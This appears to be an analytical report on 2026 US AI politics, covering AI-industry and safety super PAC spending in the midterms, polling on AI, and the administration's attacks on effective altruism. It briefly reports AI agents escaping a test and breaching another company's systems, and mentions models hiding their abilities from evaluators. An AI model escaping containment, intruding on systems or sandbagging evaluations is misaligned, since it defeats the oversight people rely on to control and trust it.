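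In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She won 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

That conclusion is too strong. Building the Future entered the race in the last weeks because Graham was already in trouble, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews did run on technology, but her agenda included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. The result does show that $4.8 million was not enough to save a Republican in a year when Democrats were winning in places they had not expected to. Senate campaigns are also expensive, so the AI groups probably had a smaller share of the advertising than in Manhattan.

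Leading the Future lost other close contests. In Montana, its Republican arm spent over $500,000 supporting Aaron Flint, one of the three candidates in supposedly reliable districts, and Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him. Flint lost, but many others were also campaigning for Democrats that autumn, so it is unclear how much the AI groups on his opponent's side contributed to the result.

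### A Democratic wave and a dislike of AI

Democrats won at least 228 House seats and will have 56 senators in January. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reports that the economy was the top issue in exit polls, followed by the state of democracy. A swing that large would have helped many of the Democrats and hurt many of the Republicans on either network's list.

Voters had also come to dislike AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Gallup had already found in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, according to Gold. A Pew poll published that November found that almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use.

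It is less clear how many people based their vote on the issue. In national exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, gives similar figures for Ohio (55%), Texas (57%) and Mississippi (53%). Yet in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In Gallup's polling, they ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

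Most of that difference comes from how the questions were asked. A voter can name several major factors but only one most important issue, and people are more likely to say a subject matters when a pollster has just named it. In all three states, voters who called AI a major factor also leaned Democratic. The issue may have swayed some of them, but many would have voted Democratic anyway and simply disliked AI as well.

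Voters could act on this dislike locally by opposing data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, though Cato notes that 21 of the successful ballot measures were in Ohio. Sherrod Brown drew on unease about data centres there in his successful campaign to return to the Senate. Two years earlier, Fairshake had targeted him as a warning to other politicians.

Opposing data centres didn't work everywhere. In Utah's Republican primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who attacked his position on a huge proposed site. Moore hadn't opposed the project, but said local people should have a say about its water. Voters who oppose data centres also don't necessarily want frontier models tested. Some may worry about their electricity bills but not about AI escaping human control.

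### Allies, deterrence and what candidates dare to say

Public First helped elect people who know AI law well. Wiener and Rutinel each wrote a major state law, and they could do more for a federal bill than several members who only vote for it. But ten winners are few among 535 members of Congress, and most of them might have won without the group. The movement's preferred candidate in New York lost, but the winner, Lasher, will also support AI rules in the House.

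Leading the Future elected more allies, though not all of them are dependable. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of its spending, wants "federal guardrails" and says AI "could also destroy our kids". Still, the group has an easier job than Public First, because a few well-placed members can weaken or stop an AI law, while passing one is much harder. Access to 40 people in safe seats may be enough to block or weaken a law.

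The safety groups seem to have deterred one kind of spending. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy as saying that the group was unlikely to repeat the sort of attack it had made on Bores. It had spent $8 million, and its opponents had spent more than twice as much in response. The group continued to support candidates, announcing $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in September and spending heavily on Graham soon afterwards.

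Guardrails Alliance used the industry's tactic too, spending over $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Unseating a sitting member sends a clearer warning than defeating a newcomer like Bores, but it is unclear from the published figures whether AI or the money decided that race either.

The effect on what candidates say is harder to trace to any group, partly because the networks said so little about AI. Most of the more than 175 AI industry campaign advertisements collected in one library did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so voters could not learn from them about the dispute behind the spending.

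Politicians would probably have become bolder about AI without Public First, given the polls, the Hugging Face breach and the anger over data centres. Candidates raised the subject themselves. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires who warn that their AI might cause human extinction while they build bunkers. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

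Money may still matter to a politician deciding whether to take the lead on AI safety legislation. Bores almost won a seat in Congress despite $8 million of attacks over an AI safety law, but he had $19 million of help. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law would have to ask whether the safety donors would provide that much support again.

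## Why did the Trump administration attack effective altruism, and do the charges hold?

The Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name less than two months before the 2026 midterm elections. In mid-September, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The slogan grew out of an almost year-old quarrel with one company, Anthropic.

### From Anthropic to effective altruism

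In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for the surge in state AI laws. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 a few weeks earlier. Sacks was accusing a business of seeking a commercial advantage, a charge he could make without mentioning EA.

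The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 Anthropic sued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism as well as the company. Nolan and Forlini quote his complaint that "sanctimonious rhetoric" was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

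Events that summer turned these quarrels into a campaign. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, his reply to the administration, Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired EA, starts his account with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within hours. Officials could no longer treat the call for a slowdown as peculiar to Anthropic, because its main rivals now agreed with it.

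Trump answered two days later. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Scribner. "The whole thing is a hoax." He wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the people who warned about AI had earlier warned about climate change (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left his formal post but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) reports that by 17 September the administration was running a meme campaign with effective altruists as the enemy.

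A memo about EA reached the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work there, though the press often calls it a White House memo. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also named Amodei as one of the network's builders and called his family's connections "the Anthropic knot".

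The memo caricatured real positions. Singer did argue that distance makes no moral difference, and some EA researchers do weigh animals' interests against people's. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile investigation by the online activist DataRepublican, cites research by the think tank Rethink Priorities that gives 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, though DataRepublican concedes that the researchers do not offer these figures as absolute ratios of worth. Many people will find such comparisons repellent, but they have no bearing on whether a company should test a model before releasing it. The memo also did not directly tie these ideas to Amodei.

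### What the administration feared

Nolan and Forlini report that one of the administration's worries was that a slowdown in AI development could bring down the American stock market, which shares in AI companies had been holding up. In *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA y por qué choca con Donald Trump*, an article for the Spanish news agency EFE, Yáñez-Richards (2026) likewise found that Trump and his allies saw warnings of catastrophe as an obstacle to growth. A fall in the market would have come at a bad time for the Republicans, who were defending their majorities in both chambers of Congress.

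The administration also worried about China. If the leader in AI gains a decisive military and economic advantage, and China won't slow down, an American pause gives China the lead without making anyone safer. Sacks held that nobody could stop the technology anyway. "We might as well be the leader," he said, as quoted in Smith's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026). *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), in the left-wing outlet Truthdig, points out that once officials treat American primacy as a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as dangerous in itself.

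The China argument is a serious objection to American companies slowing down alone, but a weaker one to an international agreement, which Trump also quickly rejected. That same month Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks by itself. The administration's chip policy also fits badly with its fear of China. It had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China more powerful chips, while AI safety groups took the more hawkish position and pressed for tighter controls.

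The timing suggests a further motive. Dozens of members of Congress had just begun promoting AI bills, and Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks on EA as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates considered Anthropic's Amodei an easy foil because of his politics. Mother Jones offers a more psychological explanation, that officials see AI as a masculine tool that only a strong ruler can control. This fairly describes the campaign's language, but concerns about the market and China are enough to explain the policy.

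### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement about controlling it. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI also signed. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their systems can do, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. At a follow-up meeting they agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027.

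The accord included outside audits, which safety advocates had been requesting for years, but it had no legal force and left the companies to hire the auditors. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarises a Washington Post report of 6 October, says that the administration and its allies were adopting some of the advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates aside. Sacks said on his podcast that professional auditors, not nonprofits, should do the checking.

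He reasonably worried that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic to be independent. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) found that others had also attacked evaluators for their EA ties. But an accounting or consulting firm that Anthropic pays also has a conflict of interest, though a more familiar one. It would also have to learn to detect models that hide their abilities, which groups like METR have spent years studying.

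### Do the rules favour large AI companies?

Many of the costs of complying with a law are fixed, so they weigh more on a small company than on a large one. The FRONTIER Act would require safety audits of companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take about 10% of revenue at a company just above the revenue threshold, but 0.1% at a company with $5 billion in revenue. A leading company could accept that cost in order to burden its challengers.

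Limits on the pace of development could also favour the leading companies, if the limits stopped others from catching up. Amodei called for such limits about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. If the law required outside testing, the testers might be people Amodei knows. One possible tester, METR, began inside an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication.

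The rules fall mainly on large AI developers, which answers much of this. In a 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. FRONTIER reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion. Even the company that pays 10% of its revenue for an audit must be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so it is a well-funded laboratory and the audit adds about 1.5% to that spending. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would owe nothing. A waiting period before companies use new frontier models to train their successors would slow the leading companies first.

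The lobbying record also counts against the charge. Meta, IBM and Nvidia fought licensing in 2024, and Meta and Microsoft backed the moratorium on state laws a year later. If these rules mainly protected large companies, several of the largest were acting against their own interests. OpenAI's support for licences in 2023 is the best evidence for Sacks's view, because a licence requirement can keep a competitor out altogether, but Anthropic's Clark opposed licensing.

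Anthropic has still acted out of ordinary commercial self-interest. SB 53, which it endorsed, required little change from the company because it already published the kind of safety plans the law requires. Export controls hurt its Chinese competitors. Its private draft bill of 2026 was weaker than FRONTIER. This self-interest gives outsiders good reason to read Anthropic's proposals closely, but it does not show that the company invented the danger.

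Anthropic does have family and funding ties to EA. Effective altruists also helped found OpenAI, according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, whose husband Holden Karnofsky had helped run Open Philanthropy, told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her colleague Amanda Askell said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Both statements may be sincere, but how people see themselves doesn't change Anthropic's ties to EA.

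EA-funded groups don't necessarily lobby for Anthropic's profits. ControlAI and PauseAI, for example, want to ban the kind of system that the company is trying to build. A better-founded worry is that Anthropic may gain influence over the movement. Many donors to AI safety campaigns work there, and Dustin Moskovitz has promised the returns on his investment in the company to philanthropy. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to give away his shares. A movement that expects much of its future income from Anthropic stock has an incentive to treat the company leniently. There is no public evidence that a funder has done so, but the share listing strengthened that incentive.

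### Was the call for a slowdown planned?

Soon after Coxon's post, right-wing influencers on X began asking who had organised it. DataRepublican says one of them, Kevin Bass, traced the money to nonprofits such as METR, and others kept coming across EA as they searched further. The Stanford Review then made the fullest version of the charge, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown.

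Its account centres on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach a week earlier. The letter acknowledged "organizational support" from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.

| Event in 2026 | Links that The Stanford Review reports | What it infers |
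|---|---|---|
| 23 July: Representatives Lieu and Obernolte introduce AI bills | Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu and first among contributors to Obernolte | Targeted activity in Congress |
| 28 July: *Pacing the Frontier* | Guidelight's Page Hedley once worked for the EA donor adviser Longview; Encode has money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | EA groups orchestrated the employees' appeal |
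| 26 August: METR and Redwood Research report on the breach | Its authors and both groups' founders have EA ties | The report prepared the ground for the next steps |
| 8 September: Coxon's post | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes earlier; Encode's Nathan Calvin reposted the thread within 15 minutes | A planned media campaign |
| 12 September: Amodei's essay | Rival chief executives endorsed it within hours | The final step in a sequence |

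Some of this holds up. The letter credits the two nonprofits, which is the best evidence of who helped. Coxon must have planned his announcement, because the newspaper interviewed him before he posted and the account he used was less than a week old. Calvin's quick repost suggests he may have known it was coming. But people who resign in protest often alert a reporter and a few allies, and none of this evidence connects Coxon's timing to Amodei's.

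The sequence of events doesn't fit well with a plan that began before the breach. Even The Stanford Review calls the breach a standalone incident, and OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it themselves. Little of the text in the two bills introduced that week was a response to it. The organisers of the letter may have acted quickly after 21 July or may already have been working on something similar, but either would be opportunism, which is common in politics and usually legal.

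The Stanford Review also makes mistakes that exaggerate the size of the network. It says that Public First is funded mainly by Anthropic, which the group's own figures contradict. It says that the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, leaving out Max Tegmark. Some of the other links it draws are very weak. It treats having an EA Forum account as evidence against several people, and reports whom Redwood's founder used to date.

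The links described in the Stanford Review article, even if accurate, are weaker evidence of a plan than it suggests. EA donors have trained or paid many of the people who study loss of control over AI, so almost any expert response to the breach would have included some of those people, whether or not it was planned. A schedule, a grant made for the purpose, or messages in which Encode, Coxon and Amodei agreed on dates would be evidence of a plan, but the article presents none of these. It ends by suggesting that safety may be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be, and concedes that a slowdown could well reduce the risk.

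### Is the fear of catastrophe a minority creed?

Michael compared the predictions of AI catastrophe to the philosophy of a death cult, and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The critics also have an argument worth answering. DataRepublican cites an effective altruist who calculated that each year of failing to secure humanity's future forfeits 10¹⁴ potential lives. By that figure, reducing the chance of losing them by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives, so anyone who reasons this way can justify alarm on almost no evidence.

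But few of the prominent warnings depend on such calculations. Amodei's 10–25% chance of catastrophe would matter a great deal even to someone who cared only about people alive today. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are not part of EA, have warned of extinction. As Singer notes, Alan Turing worried in the 1950s about machines outstripping people, half a century before the movement existed. Altman and Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, endorsed Amodei's call. Company leaders can profit from making their products sound powerful, but that motive does not easily explain why they would ask the government to slow them down.

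Bengio's view that catastrophe is a real possibility has wide support among scientists and company leaders outside EA. Malo Bourgon's expectation of extinction is much closer to a minority belief, and Yann LeCun rejects both views.

The agreement is also not entirely independent of EA. EA money supported the nonprofits behind both open letters of 2023. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending EA's New York conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. If he is right, EA did much to spread the fear, though Hinton and Bengio were better placed than almost anyone to reject it if they thought it baseless.

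In an editorial, The Economist calls the administration's attacks "too crude". It credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and says that many recent incidents resemble scenarios they blogged about years ago. That is good evidence that they understood where the technology was going, but weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which is a much larger claim than that an AI agent could break into another company's website.

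The administration has acted as if at least some of AI's risks are real. It signed the accord, and Trump asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU.*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio. Officials might have had hacking in mind rather than the end of humanity, but the administration accepted part of the argument it was mocking when it sought to have auditors watch what models can do.

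### Criticism from the left

Some of Trump's opponents also criticized EA. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy" and that their claims about AI safety are false. The donor had a financial interest in saying so, but Gyauch-Lewis's argument does not depend on that interest.

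The criticism from the left is in some ways harder to answer than the memo. EA encouraged people to make fortunes and give them away, and its largest donors made theirs from Facebook and cryptocurrency. They then chose which dangers to pay full-time staff to raise in Washington. Singer replies that the giving works, citing GiveWell's estimate that the more than $2.6 billion donated so far to the charities it recommends will save over 340,000 lives. That is an impressive answer to the claim that EA is merely an excuse for being rich, but it doesn't address whether a few donors should have so much say over public policy, however well they choose.

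The Economist notes that effective altruists helped to start AI companies because they thought people who understood the dangers should be in control, but competition between those companies probably made AI advance faster. Both sides could use this point. Left-wing critics also dislike the administration's alternative. Smith notes that its March framework left out algorithmic bias, most data privacy issues and AI's environmental effects, subjects that Deborah Raji and others had accused EA of crowding out.

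### What the attacks cost the movement

The clearest loss is in access to the executive branch. Sacks and Michael joined the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump set up in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Soon after Sacks criticised METR, Anthropic said it would set up an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. The timing suggests the criticism had an effect, although Anthropic had other reasons to want an evaluator the White House would accept. If the accord's auditors also come from large firms, EA-linked evaluators will lose work they had largely to themselves.

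Other setbacks began before the campaign. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird". The federal centre that tests AI models, which now has "Superintelligence" in its name, hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Officials have since asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration will change or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope the connection will increase its budget of $10 million a year.

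The movement's funding shows no visible damage. Anthropic's listing gave its employees shares that they could sell and donate. In July Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to check whether AI advocates were properly disclosing money linked to hostile foreign governments (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, so that inquiry would not obviously concern him. When *Congressional Investigations*, a tracker by the nonprofit-law group ICNL, was updated on 19 November, its newest entry was about media and activist groups allegedly linked to a businessman in Shanghai.

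The publicity may even have helped EA. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that people were now "curious to learn about us". Based on Nolan and Forlini's reading of the polls, public worry about AI seems to have grown while the administration was mocking it, though that summer's safety incidents alone could explain the rise.

Most Republican allies in Congress kept supporting AI safety legislation. Celeste Maloy put her name to the SAFE AI Act two months after the attacks began. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written for the EA careers group 80,000 Hours, Wiblin lists Senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the leaders of the push for AI rules. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes, which would require 11 Republicans to defy Trump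 on a subject he has called a hoax.
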